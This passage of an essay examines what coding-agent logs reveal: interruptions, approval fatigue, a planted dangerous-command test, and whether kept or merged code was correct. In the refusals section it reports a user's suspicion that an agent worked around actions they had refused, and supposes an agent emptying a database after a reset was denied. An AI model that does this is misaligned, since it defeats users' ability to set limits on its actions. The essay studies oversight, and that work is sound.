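| Not listed | 32% | Unknown |

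About half of interruptions (49%) have a reason that suggests failure, and 19% have one that doesn't. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't cover the other 32%. The share of interruptions that point to a failure could be as low as 17%, if users had left out all the missing context themselves and every unlisted reason was harmless. It could be as high as 81%, if the cases of missing context and the unlisted reasons were all failures.

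Much of that range comes from the first row, which combines two kinds of events. A user who stops the agent because it is editing the wrong file is correcting a mistake. The programmer in the online-shop example, who remembered one of the payment provider's rules, may have stopped an agent that had done nothing wrong yet.

Tang and colleagues tried to identify the causes of a related set of cases, the failures that programmers pushed back on. They traced 15.36% to unclear or incomplete instructions and couldn't determine the cause of another 26.85% from the log. The language model that assigned the causes matched the experts' labels only 72% of the time. The study also included only cases already classified as breakdowns, so user omissions may account for a larger share of interruptions than of these cases.

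The second row also covers more than failures. An agent that does far more than the user wanted has failed, but one that hangs may be waiting for an overloaded server. Claude inferred all these reasons from transcripts that often don't state them, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the sessions by hand.

### What people say when asked

Asking users avoids some of this guesswork. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 tasks on websites with an agent's help, then asked them about the times they had stepped in.

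Some participants stepped in to correct errors, such as a click on the wrong part of a page or a loop of useless actions. Others stepped in because the agent wasn't following their preferences. Sometimes it had ignored a stated requirement, such as shoes under $100, but sometimes the user had never stated the preference. Participants who asked for toothpaste might think to specify a brand only when they saw what the agent was doing. Such a case could reasonably go under either "missing context" or "changed requirements" in Anthropic's list, so the percentages depend on how the labeler separates the two.

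People also stepped in to help with complicated menus and captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Some stopped the agent because they feared it would make a mistake they couldn't undo. The log can't show whether the agent would have made that mistake.

A timely interruption can also be the reason a session succeeds. If a user stops an agent that is searching the wrong folder and points it to the right one, the session may end well even though that turn went badly. A developer who labels whole sessions will count that as a success, while one who labels turns may count it as a failure.

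*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) goes further and treats interruptions as a normal part of the work. This benchmark for web agents records how many actions an agent takes to complete a task. It then replays the run, inserts a message that changes the request after a set fraction of those actions, and lets the agent continue. Because the test inserts the message however well the agent is doing, the interruption isn't evidence about the agent's earlier work, and only what the agent does afterward counts.

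### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. If interruptions mainly reflected failure, the rate should fall as people learn to give clearer instructions.

Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. By default, Claude Code shows an approval prompt before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share rose to over 40%.

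Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent. Experienced users let it run, watch, and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. If an agent attempts something unwanted in 10 out of 100 turns and the user always notices, a user who reviews every step will refuse 10 times and never interrupt. A user with auto-approval will interrupt 10 times and never refuse, even though the agent is equally bad in both cases.

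The switch to auto-approval is unlikely to explain the whole increase, however. If it did, the rate for each kind of session would stay the same and only the mix would change. Let *m* be the interruption rate in sessions with manual approval and *a* the rate in sessions with auto-approval, and assume that both kinds have equally many turns. Then

0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5% for new users

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9% for experienced users

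The solution is *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%, so users would have to interrupt auto-approved turns 21 times as often as the others. Anthropic's figures don't rule that out, but something else probably changed as well.

Harder tasks could explain why experienced users interrupt more often. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may take on harder tasks, and it found that interruptions become more common as tasks get more complex. Harder tasks can also take longer, which gives the user more time to interrupt. Someone who interrupts on average once per 20 minutes of agent work will interrupt about 5% of one-minute turns and nearly 10% of two-minute turns. Doubling the length of turns would therefore be enough to produce an increase like the one Anthropic found, even if the agent made no more mistakes per minute.

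The beginners and the experienced users may also be different kinds of people. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who tried the product and gave up appear only among the beginners. Part of the difference may therefore be between casual and heavy users, rather than a change in the same people as they gained experience.

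Guo and colleagues also found that users differ in how they step in, even though half of the tasks in their study were the same for everyone. They sorted the 20 participants into four groups:

- **Hands-off** users rarely stepped in.
- **Hands-on** users stepped in often and alternated with the agent.
- **Collaborative** users made short, early corrections and then handed control back.
- **Takeover** users seldom stepped in, usually did so late, and tended to finish the task themselves.

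Twenty people are too few to show how common each style is. But takeover users often interrupted to complete the task themselves, while collaborative users usually interrupted to give the agent new guidance and let it carry on. A log that records who acts next can distinguish these two kinds of interruption.

### More interruptions with experience, fewer over time

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

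The two trends are compatible because the first compares users with different amounts of experience and the second compares different months. In the following invented example, experienced users interrupt twice as often as new ones, and an improved agent cuts both groups' rates by a third.

| | August | December |
|---|---|---|
| New users: interruptions per 100 turns | 6 | 4 |
| Experienced users: interruptions per 100 turns | 12 | 8 |
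| Share of turns from experienced users | 20% | 80% |
| All users: interruptions per 100 turns | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The overall interruption rate stays the same even though the agent has improved for everyone, because more of the turns now come from experienced users, who interrupt a lot. If their share of turns had grown more, the rate would have risen.

Anthropic's staff presumably gained experience during those months, so by the first trend they should have intervened more. They intervened less, which is some evidence that the agent got better. It isn't proof, because the number of interventions per session would also fall if sessions became shorter or easier. The success rate isn't fully independent confirmation, because Claude judged it from the same sessions and may have rated some lower because they were interrupted.

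As with complaints, a fair comparison of two versions of an agent requires similar users and similar tasks. For interruptions, it also requires the same approval settings. Random assignment, as in Meta's A/B test, balances all three across the versions. A difference between a beginner's interruption rate and an expert's mostly reflects differences between the users.

### Agents that stop to ask

Interruption rates are hard to compare between datasets, and even a stable rate within one dataset can have more than one explanation. Baumann and colleagues found that users in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions interrupted 4.5% of turns. The rate varied only from 3.5% to 5.2% depending on how much of the committed code the agent had written. It also stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, which could mean that the agents' behavior hardly changed, or that improvements and changes in the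 mix of users and projects offset each other.

These early adopters interrupt about half as often as Anthropic's experienced users, though one might expect similar rates. One reason may be that the sessions missing from SWE-chat include those that a user interrupted and then abandoned. SWE-chat's turns are also shorter, with a median of about 20 seconds compared with 45 seconds in Anthropic's data, so users have less time to interrupt.

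The two datasets differ even more in how often the agent stops by itself. In Anthropic's data, Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, the agent asks in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt. Part of the gap may come from how the stops were counted, since SWE-chat's figure seems to be based on the agent's use of a question-asking tool, while Anthropic had Claude classify the stops.

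Anthropic also published the common reasons for those stops. In 35% of cases Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. It asked for credentials or access in 12% and for approval in 11%, but in those cases it may have been certain about what to do and only lacked the means or permission to do it.

An agent's questions can lower the interruption rate by preventing wrong guesses or merely by adding turns. Suppose an agent guesses wrong in 10 out of 100 turns and users interrupt half of those guesses, for a rate of 5%. If it asks before 6 of the 10 guesses, it makes only 4 wrong guesses and users interrupt about 2, which is a real improvement. But a question can also split one piece of work into two turns. A task with one interruption in 10 turns has a rate of 10%. If the agent asks ten pointless questions along the way, the same task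 may take 20 turns, which halves the rate even though the agent did no better. A developer therefore has to read the interruption rate together with the number of questions and, ideally, check whether the questions were necessary.

Some products invite the user to step in at a particular point. Claude Code, for example, has a planning mode in which the agent works out a plan before it changes any files. Baumann and colleagues found that the step from planning to execution was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. They interpret this as users redirecting the agent before it edits any code. The plan may have been bad, but the user may also have been using planning mode as intended, to revise a draft while it is still easy to change.

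To help agents ask at the right time, Guo and colleagues trained models on their participants' sessions to predict at each step whether the user was about to intervene, and to choose between asking the user and continuing. When they built these models into a working web agent, users rated it 36.8% more useful. However, the training data show when people took control, not when the agent was wrong. A model trained on them could ask a cautious user about a correct step, or continue after a mistake that a hands-off user wouldn't have noticed.

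### Runs that nobody interrupts

A run without interruptions is weak evidence of success, because the user may not have been watching. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten said they often watch the agent to catch errors, and one recalled stopping an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". But eleven also said they switch to other work while they wait.

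Watching the agent doesn't always help either. Most participants found its running account of its work hard to follow. One watched for the agent to finish but regularly missed it. Another, who said "I basically trust it," couldn't evaluate the agent's work at all.

The longest turns probably get the least attention. Jellyfish Research calls supervision low when the user is active for no more than 30% of a turn. By that measure, 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of turns outside the longest 10%. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but less than 1% of a two-hour one.

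Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes mislabeled them as involving a human. As agents take on longer and harder work, fewer people may be able to stop them, and the interruption rate could fall for that reason alone.

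A better display could lead users to interrupt an agent more often simply because they can see what it is doing. Pu and colleagues built a side panel that lists an agent's decisions as it works, and tested it with 16 people. The panel helped participants notice gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. A company that added such a panel might therefore see more interruptions from the same users of the same agent.

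## Whether approving or refusing an action shows a considered judgment

Users can interrupt an agent only if they are watching it. An approval prompt makes the agent wait, so the log records a decision whenever the user answers. An approval is evidence that the action was right, and a refusal that it was wrong, only if the user read the prompt, understood what the action would do and decided on that basis.

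Long before agents existed, security researchers had reasons to doubt that approving or refusing a request shows a considered judgment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) summarizes older work showing that phone users paid limited attention to Android's permission requests and often didn't understand them. It also reports that people's responses to browser warnings depended on how the warning looked, and that they paid less attention after seeing the same kind of message repeatedly. The equivalent for agents is approval fatigue, in which users who have seen many prompts start to approve without checking.

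### How often users say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through permission prompts by reflex, and the rejected plans as a sign that they consider other requests more carefully.

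But careful users would also have a high approval rate if nearly all requests were harmless, and Anthropic says that most are probably safe and routine. Suppose that 1 request in 100 deserves a refusal. A user who reads every prompt and judges perfectly will approve 99%, while one who never reads them will approve 100%. The actual rate, 97%, is lower than both. Unlike a single command, a plan contains many choices and is easy to revise, so a careful reader could well want changes to two plans in five.

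The 97% also covers only the prompts that users still see. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version have created a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off, a setting that experienced users choose more often. The figure therefore partly leaves out the people most tired of prompts. It also leaves out many routine commands, so a user who has allowed all the harmless ones may then refuse a larger share of the remaining prompts without becoming more careful.

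Even the log's codes for human decisions don't give an exact count of those decisions. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user lets Claude Code edit files for the rest of a session, the log records the same code as for a one-time approval. In sessions that run through Anthropic's developer kit, later actions covered by a permanent approval also carry the code for the user's decision, so one click can look like hundreds of approvals. A prompt that the user dismisses without answering counts as a rejection.

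### A dangerous command among the routine ones

A more direct test is to show people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

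Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The other 86.4% of testers approved a request that was not harmless, so their approvals can't be defended on the grounds that most requests are.

It is less certain how well the result applies to ordinary work. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk, and may have assumed that nothing there could do any damage. They also didn't know the project as well as programmers know their own. Both would make them less careful than real users, though knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the figures to justify making an automated check the default in place of most prompts, so a poor result for human reviewers helped its case.

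Fatigue may not be the only explanation for the drop in the refusal rate from 17% to 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who quickly approve everything get through more prompts, they will be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50, and that group's refusal rate will be lower even if nobody's attention declined.

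The 13.6% also reflects two possible problems. Testers may have approved the command without reading it, or read it without seeing the danger. If half of those who read it recognized the danger, about 27% of testers must have read it. Showing a similar group the same command and asking directly whether it is safe would estimate the share of readers who recognize the danger.

A user can read an approval prompt carefully and still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The agent had been running with automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide in 31 (some reports belong to both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving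 it allows whatever code is in that script to run. People mostly post about agents when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often approvals lead to harm.

### When people do tell requests apart

People did much better in an experiment with plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them. Each prompt described the action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

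One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved about 94% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the unnecessary ones, so they were clearly not approving everything. Among the unnecessary actions, 30 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were traveling. The other five, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet, got 11 or 12 approvals each.

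In this group, a refusal was a good sign that the assistant had gone beyond the task. The participants refused 142 of the 238 actions that were outside the task and about 22 of the 374 necessary ones, so 87% of refusals were of actions outside the task. But that share was high partly because 39% of the assistant's actions were outside the task. If only 1% had been, the same refusal rates would have given a share of about 9%.

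Yan's participants refused about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The difference in setting could explain this gap, since Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts and answering them was their only task, whereas the testers were in the middle of a coding task. Frequent overreach may also have kept Yan's participants alert. Neither group had real money or data at stake, so the lack of stakes alone can't easily explain the testers' low refusal rate.

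Yan's results also show that a user can give considered approval to an action that went beyond the agent's instructions. Nobody had asked the agent to call the airport, so it overstepped the request, but a traveler might be glad that it called. Yan therefore separates whether an action was within the request from whether the user wanted it. Conversely, a task sometimes requires a purchase that the user would still rather not leave to an agent.

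Approvals also aren't a reliable guide to what people want in general. Another group of 35 set their own rules for when the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Before the simulated day began, participants had also said which actions on a list the assistant should never take. People in this group were later asked to approve 56 of those actions, and they approved 24. The context may have changed their minds, or they may have stopped thinking about the prompts. Yan's data can't show which.

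### What users say about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

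A much smaller study got a worse result. Before testing a new permission tool in *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people about their habits. Three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Neither study used a random sample, and people may overstate how careful they are. In Yan's experiment, participants reported feeling in control under all three permission designs, including the one in which they let the most overreach through.

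Users may sensibly click through routine prompts and save their attention for risky ones. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. But a clearly dangerous command in the middle of ordinary work should have caught their attention, and most of Anthropic's testers let it pass.

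Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline and shouldn't count as a stable preference. A tool that learns from a user's past answers which actions to allow could therefore permanently allow actions that the user habitually approved without reading.

### What a refusal says about the action

Because users refuse so few requests, a refusal looks more informative than an approval. How much more depends on the share of requests that are dangerous, which nobody has measured. The table uses an assumed share of 1%. It also uses assumed refusal rates of 13.6% for dangerous requests, the rate among the testers, and 3% for all requests, the rate among Claude Code's users.

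| Per 10,000 prompts | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 14 | 286 | 300 |
| Approved | 86 | 9,614 | 9,700 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Under these assumptions, dangerous requests make up less than 5% of refusals. The general formula is

dangerous share of refusals = dangerous share of requests × 13.6% ÷ 3%

If 5% of requests were dangerous, they would make up about 23% of refusals, and they would make up half if 11% were dangerous. Real users may also catch more dangerous requests than the testers did. But even if users refused half of them, dangerous requests would make up only about 17% of refusals, assuming 1% of requests are dangerous.

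A refused request is about 4.5 times as likely to be dangerous as an average one, so refusals are worth reading. A developer learns almost nothing from an approval, because about 0.9% of approved requests are dangerous, compared with 1% of all requests.

Some of the other 286 refusals caught real mistakes. An agent that tries to edit the wrong file has made a mistake even if the edit would do no damage. But most of the refusals probably reflect a preference, a doubt or a change of plan. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees prefers to delete files personally, even when the agent has a good reason to delete them. Another refuses every command that needs administrator rights. In the survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. If a task requires that access, these users will refuse a correct request.

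### Refusing one action or the whole approach

A "No" applies to a single action, but the user may object to the idea behind it. In the online-shop example, the programmer refused to let the agent reset the test database, perhaps because a colleague was using it. The agent might then make a copy and reset that, which would respect the reason for the refusal. Or it might instead empty the original database one table at a time, which would do the same harm. A log without command text could show both as a refusal followed by a successful action.

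One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do". It may have found a legitimate alternative, since agents normally look for another way after a refusal. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method stayed within the limits they had tried to set.

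Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let users say which kind of refusal they mean. They distinguish forbidding an agent to read a password file from forbidding it to do anything that requires the password. If the system offers only a "No" button, a user who means the broader refusal has to explain it in a message, and the exported log may omit that message's text.

Counting refusals can overstate how often users object. If a user objects to an approach and the agent tries four versions of it, the log may contain four refusals for one objection. An agent that gives up after the first refusal will have a lower refusal rate, even if it leaves the job unfinished. To count objections, a developer should group refusals of the same approach and read what the user wrote next.

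### Telling attention from habit

The time users take to approve or refuse an action is one way to tell whether they considered the decision. Claude Code can record this time, but the tracing feature that does so is off by default. A long wait is ambiguous, because the user may have been studying the command or may have been away from the computer.

Elapsed time can be a misleading measure of how carefully people review an action. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the early and later reviews of individual people who review changes that coding agents submit to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, yet the time until they finished a review became 3.5 times as long. Yu and colleagues think it more likely that the changes were waiting in a longer queue and getting less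 inspection than that reviewers were becoming more thorough.

The rise in approvals doesn't seem to come from reviewers becoming more lenient in general, because approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. The typical size of the agents' changes also stayed about the same. Some of the rise could still come from agents writing better code or reviewers learning what they can safely skip. Reviewers were also looking at finished code, which takes far more effort than answering a prompt to approve an action.

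Very short waits are easier to interpret. Nobody can read an unfamiliar five-line script in half a second, though that may be enough to recognize a command they have approved twenty times before. A developer could check whether a user takes longer over long or unfamiliar commands than over short, familiar ones. If the waits are equally short, the user probably isn't reading the commands.

Planted prompts would be a stronger test, particularly in people's own projects. Users would have to agree to them beforehand, and the developer would have to place them at random points in the session so that users who click quickly don't get more of the late ones. Some should be unusual but harmless, because otherwise a user who refuses anything strange would get a perfect score. They would also have to be rare, because users who expect a trick every few minutes will read more carefully than usual, and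 the test would overstate how much attention users pay to ordinary prompts.

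## Whether keeping or deleting code shows that it was right or wrong

A programmer who approved an edit without reading it can still delete the code later. In the online-shop example, the programmer accepted the line that disabled the Pay button and saved it in a commit. In a project with several members, the commit would normally have gone into a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review before someone merges it into the main version. After the merge, the line would have stayed until someone edited it, deleted it or undid the whole commit by reverting it.

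Someone could have rejected the line at any of these stages, but they would have known different things about it at each one. A programmer about to commit a line has seen it run a few times at most, while customers may have used it for months before someone reverts it.

### What reaches the commit

Acceptance rates date from the code-completion tools that came before agents, as Xia and Miller (2026) note in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* Programmers were looking at short suggestions, so the share they accepted was a reasonable measure of usefulness. An agent may edit twenty files in one turn, often without having to ask, so the user's decision to commit the work is now more informative than whether they accepted the edits.

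Baumann and colleagues measure how much of an agent's code is committed. They replay every edit the agent made in a SWE-chat session, label each line as the agent's or as already there, and compare the result with the committed files. Their first measure, coding efficiency, is the share of all the lines the agent wrote that end up in the commit. Their second, the code survival rate, is the same share but leaves out lines that the agent itself later overwrote.

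Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines in total, overwrites 100 of them itself, and the user drops another 300. That leaves 600 lines in the commit:

coding efficiency = 600 / 1,000 = 60%

code survival rate = 600 / 900 = 67%

In the September 2026 release, the coding efficiency, which is the share of agent-written code that reached a commit, was 59.4%, and the code survival rate was 65.4%. In April, the figures were 44% and 50.3%, so both measures have risen by about 15 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues described the 44% as the share of code that survived, but it was the coding efficiency, and comparing it with the new survival rate would give a misleading rise of 21 points.

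Agents now write nearly all the code in a larger share of sessions, but that explains little of the increase in efficiency. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, efficiency rose from 59.0% to 65.0%. In sessions where both the user and the agent contributed, it rose from 38.2% to 55.9%. If overall efficiency is a weighted average of these two, the change in weights alone would have raised it by only about 2 points.

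Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether the deleted code had moved to another file, and found that this is rare. In 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. In 4 it came back with few changes, and in 4 the committed code somewhat resembled it.

Most deletions are real, but the deleted code may still have been fine. If a programmer asks for three versions of a page and keeps one, the agent's code has a survival rate of about 33%, even though the agent did exactly what it was told. A temporary script that helped find a bug also lowers the survival rate if the user deletes it before committing.

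### More code kept, more security findings

The same dataset provides the strongest evidence that kept code isn't necessarily correct. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit, and counted the new findings in the files the commit changed.

| Who wrote the committed code | Share of the agent's code kept | New security findings per 1,000 lines |
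|---|---|---|
| The agent, almost entirely | 65.0% | 0.47 |
| The user and the agent | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The user alone | – | 0.12 |

Users kept more of the agent's code in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of it, but that code had about three times as many security findings per line as jointly written code. Ranking the two kinds of session by how much code users kept would therefore put the less secure kind first. Baumann and colleagues point out that users may keep more because the agent's work suits the request better or because they check it less.

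The threefold gap may overstate the difference in security risk, because a Semgrep finding isn't a confirmed vulnerability. Of the findings, 33% come from one rule, which flags automated builds that identify an outside component by a label its owner could later point at different code. Another 13% involve JavaScript that builds file paths from unchecked input. If people who leave all the coding to agents also ask for more automated builds, part of the gap reflects the kind of work they requested.

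The size of the gap also varies. In April the rates were 0.76 and 0.14, more than a fivefold difference, and commits written almost entirely by agents also removed more findings than jointly written ones (0.52 per 1,000 lines against 0.08). Even 0.47 per 1,000 is only one finding in about 2,100 lines, so most of the code users keep has no finding.

Xia and Miller found a smaller difference in the same direction across 182 open-source projects. Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many Semgrep findings per line as human commits, and 1.51 times as many of the most serious kind. They controlled for differences between projects, so the gap isn't just due to agents working on less secure software.

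### Merged and rejected pull requests

Much of the research on pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026). The share of agent pull requests that projects merge varies by sample. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71.48% of 33,596 agent pull requests, but only 43.04% of Copilot's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects had merged 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of humans'.

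A rejection carries some information about quality, since *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* also found that unmerged pull requests failed more automated checks. But many rejections have other causes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests. In 35.7%, there was clear evidence that the agent had failed, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, for example because the change duplicated another one or everyone had stopped working on it. The reason for the remaining 33.1% was unclear, often because someone had closed the request without a comment. The share of rejections due to agent failure could therefore be from about 36% to 69%.

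This can make comparisons between agents misleading. In the data that Peralta and colleagues used, projects rejected 46% of the pull requests by Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, and 29% of those by OpenAI's Codex. But only 24% of Devin's sampled rejections were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. Multiplying these rates gives clear failures in about 11% of all Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's. This difference could be due to chance, and the unexplained rejections could reverse it, but it shows no sign of the large gap seen in the rejection rates.

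A merge is also ambiguous evidence that an agent's code was right. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests. In 7.7% of them, the agent revised the code in response to feedback before it was merged, and in another 7.7% a human reviewer added commits. In 79.1% there was no visible feedback or correction.

Some merges happen too fast for much review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) studied pull requests meant to make software run faster. Among those that were merged, the median time to merge was 0.03 hours (just under two minutes) for agents' pull requests and 2.65 hours for humans'. The person who merged an agent's pull request may have watched the agent write the code, but two minutes is too little time to test it much.

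In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), AI agents were the only reviewers of 57.63% of the agent pull requests that had a recorded review. The paper cautions that maintainers can inspect a change without leaving a comment, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked. Xia and Miller found that when the share of pull requests a project merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, people changed its agent-written code about 6% faster relative to its human-written code. This is a correlation, and teams that skip reviews may be careless in other ways too.

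*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) estimated how often merged changes turn out to be faulty by looking for later pull requests that repaired them. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% were followed within 30 days by a bug fix in at least one of the same files. When a language model and human readers checked whether the fix actually repaired the earlier change, the share fell to 4.5%. Treating every later fix to the same file as a repair would therefore be wrong for about four in five of the merges followed by such a fix.

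In the same projects over the same period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human ones (margin of error 1.10 to 2.39). So a merge is somewhat weaker evidence of correctness for agent code than for human code. More than 95% of the merges in each group had no verified fix, but some of those may have had bugs that nobody had found or that someone repaired without a pull request.

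### Survival curves and hazard ratios

To follow code for longer, researchers use survival curves, a method borrowed from medicine. Each curve shows the share of lines that nobody has changed or deleted after one day, two days and so on. Lines still intact when the study ends count only for the days they were observed, because nobody knows how much longer they will last.

A hazard ratio compares how fast people change two groups of lines. Suppose each month people change 2% of the remaining human-written lines and 3% of the remaining agent-written lines. The hazard ratio is 3/2, or 1.5. After six months, about 89% of the human-written lines and 83% of the agent-written lines would be unchanged. A ratio of 1 means both groups change at the same rate, and a ratio below 1 means the agent-written lines last longer.

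Counting the surviving lines can give a different answer. In Xia and Miller's study, 75.8% of agent-written lines were intact at the end, compared with 65.6% of human-written ones. But the agents' lines tended to be newer, so people had had less time to change them, and people rewrite code much more often in some projects than in others. The hazard ratio allows for both by comparing lines of the same age within the same project, and it was 1.11, slightly to the agents' disadvantage. Its margin of error runs from 0.85 to 1.45, so there may be no difference.

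### Whether agent code lasts as long as human code

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) tested the idea that agent code is disposable, meaning that projects merge it quickly and soon throw it out. One source of this idea is a report by the analytics company GitClear, which found that churn, or code rewritten or deleted within two weeks, had doubled since 2021. The rise coincided with the spread of AI tools, but totals for all code can't show whether the AI-written lines were the ones that changed.

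Rahman and Shihab tracked individual lines of code from AIDev pull requests in 215 projects. Agent lines lasted longer than human lines in the same project, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. Most of the difference came from Copilot (0.75) and Codex (0.69). Devin's lines lasted about as long as human lines (0.96), and there was too little code from Cursor and Claude Code to judge. In the first two weeks, people changed 9.6% of human lines, 8.3% of lines from agents that a developer supervises, and 12.0% of Devin's lines.

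The advantage held only when every pull request was weighted equally. When every line of code was weighted equally instead, a few huge pull requests dominated and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab therefore analyzed the same code in 88 ways. For the supervised agents, mostly Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the advantage but almost never its direction, while for Devin the result depended on the method.

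Results can depend on whether an analysis treats lines of code as independent, because a single decision can delete thousands of lines in one commit. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, it did so in only 3, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

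Researchers must also choose how to identify a line of code after the file changes. If someone adds a comment at the top of a file, every line below it moves down, so a program that looks for line 40 finds a different line. Rahman and colleagues checked 299 lines by hand and estimated that when a method based on line numbers reported a change, it was right only 35.9% of the time. A method that follows the line itself was right 98.7% of the time.

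Third-party files can distort the comparison too. Programmers often copy whole libraries into a project and later replace them all at once. With such files included and every line counted equally, the share of human-written lines that changed rose from 30.1% to 50.3%, mostly because of one bundled file.

### Bug fixes and reverts

Even if agent code lasts as long as human code, more of its changes may be bug fixes. Xia and Miller found that bug-fixing commits changed agent lines at 1.51 times the rate of human lines (margin of error 1.06 to 2.16). By 180 days after the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. People had changed or removed about a quarter of all agent lines by the end of the study, so most changes had some other purpose. A large relative difference in bug fixes therefore barely affects overall survival.

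These numbers depend on which commits are counted as bug fixes. Xia and Miller identified fixes mainly by words in the commit message. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the result changed with how they classified the commits. Language models matched human labels about as well as two people matched each other, but keyword rules did much worse. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted verified fixes, which are better evidence because people and a language model compared each fix with the change it was supposed to repair. Their count also suggests more bugs in agent code.

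A revert seems to be the clearest sign that a team rejected merged code, but reverts are too rare to show whether this happens more often to agent code than to human code. Xia and Miller's hazard ratio for reverts was 1.42, with a margin of error from 0.57 to 3.54, so agent code could be far more prone to reverts than human code, or considerably less. A team may also revert working code because the team no longer needs it, as with the old Pay button.

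### How researchers decide who wrote a line

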